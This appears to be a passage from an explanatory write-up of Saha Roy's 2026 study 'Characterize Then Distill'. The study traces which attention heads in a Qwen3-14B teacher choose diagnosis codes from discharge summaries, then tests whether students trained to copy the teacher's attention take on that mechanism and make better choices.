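In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) applied a similar idea to a task with thousands of possible answers. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, reads a hospital discharge summary and chooses diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. It writes each code one token at a time, so each choice happens at a known token. Saha Roy removed attention heads at those tokens and copied their outputs into the model while it read another patient's summary. Eight of the 1,600 heads accounted for much of the choice of a code's first letter. Removing them took away 62% of the teacher's preference for that letter, and copying their outputs restored 67% of it in the other patient's case.

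The student then trained on the teacher's reasoning traces and learned to attend to the same parts of the text as the teacher when choosing between two similar codes. Saha Roy tested how much of that choice the student's own most important attention heads could restore. For a 3-billion-parameter student, the share was 42% before training, 48% to 53% after training on traces alone, and 77% with the attention training. When attention was supervised at random tokens instead, the share fell to 30%.

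Saha Roy doesn't claim that the student copied the teacher's algorithm, and detected no improvement in the student's choice of codes when both kinds of training used the same numerical precision. The student that changed most could barely do the task, scoring about 0.05 out of 1 on F1 with or without the attention training.

Students with the attention training also attended more to the passages that human coders had marked as evidence. But deleting those passages weakened their choices barely more than it did for students trained on traces alone. In a separate test on 33 cases with altered evidence, Saha Roy also detected no improvement in the students' responses. A test this small could easily miss a modest effect, but the students seem to have learned which passages the teacher attends to without relying much more on the content of those passages.
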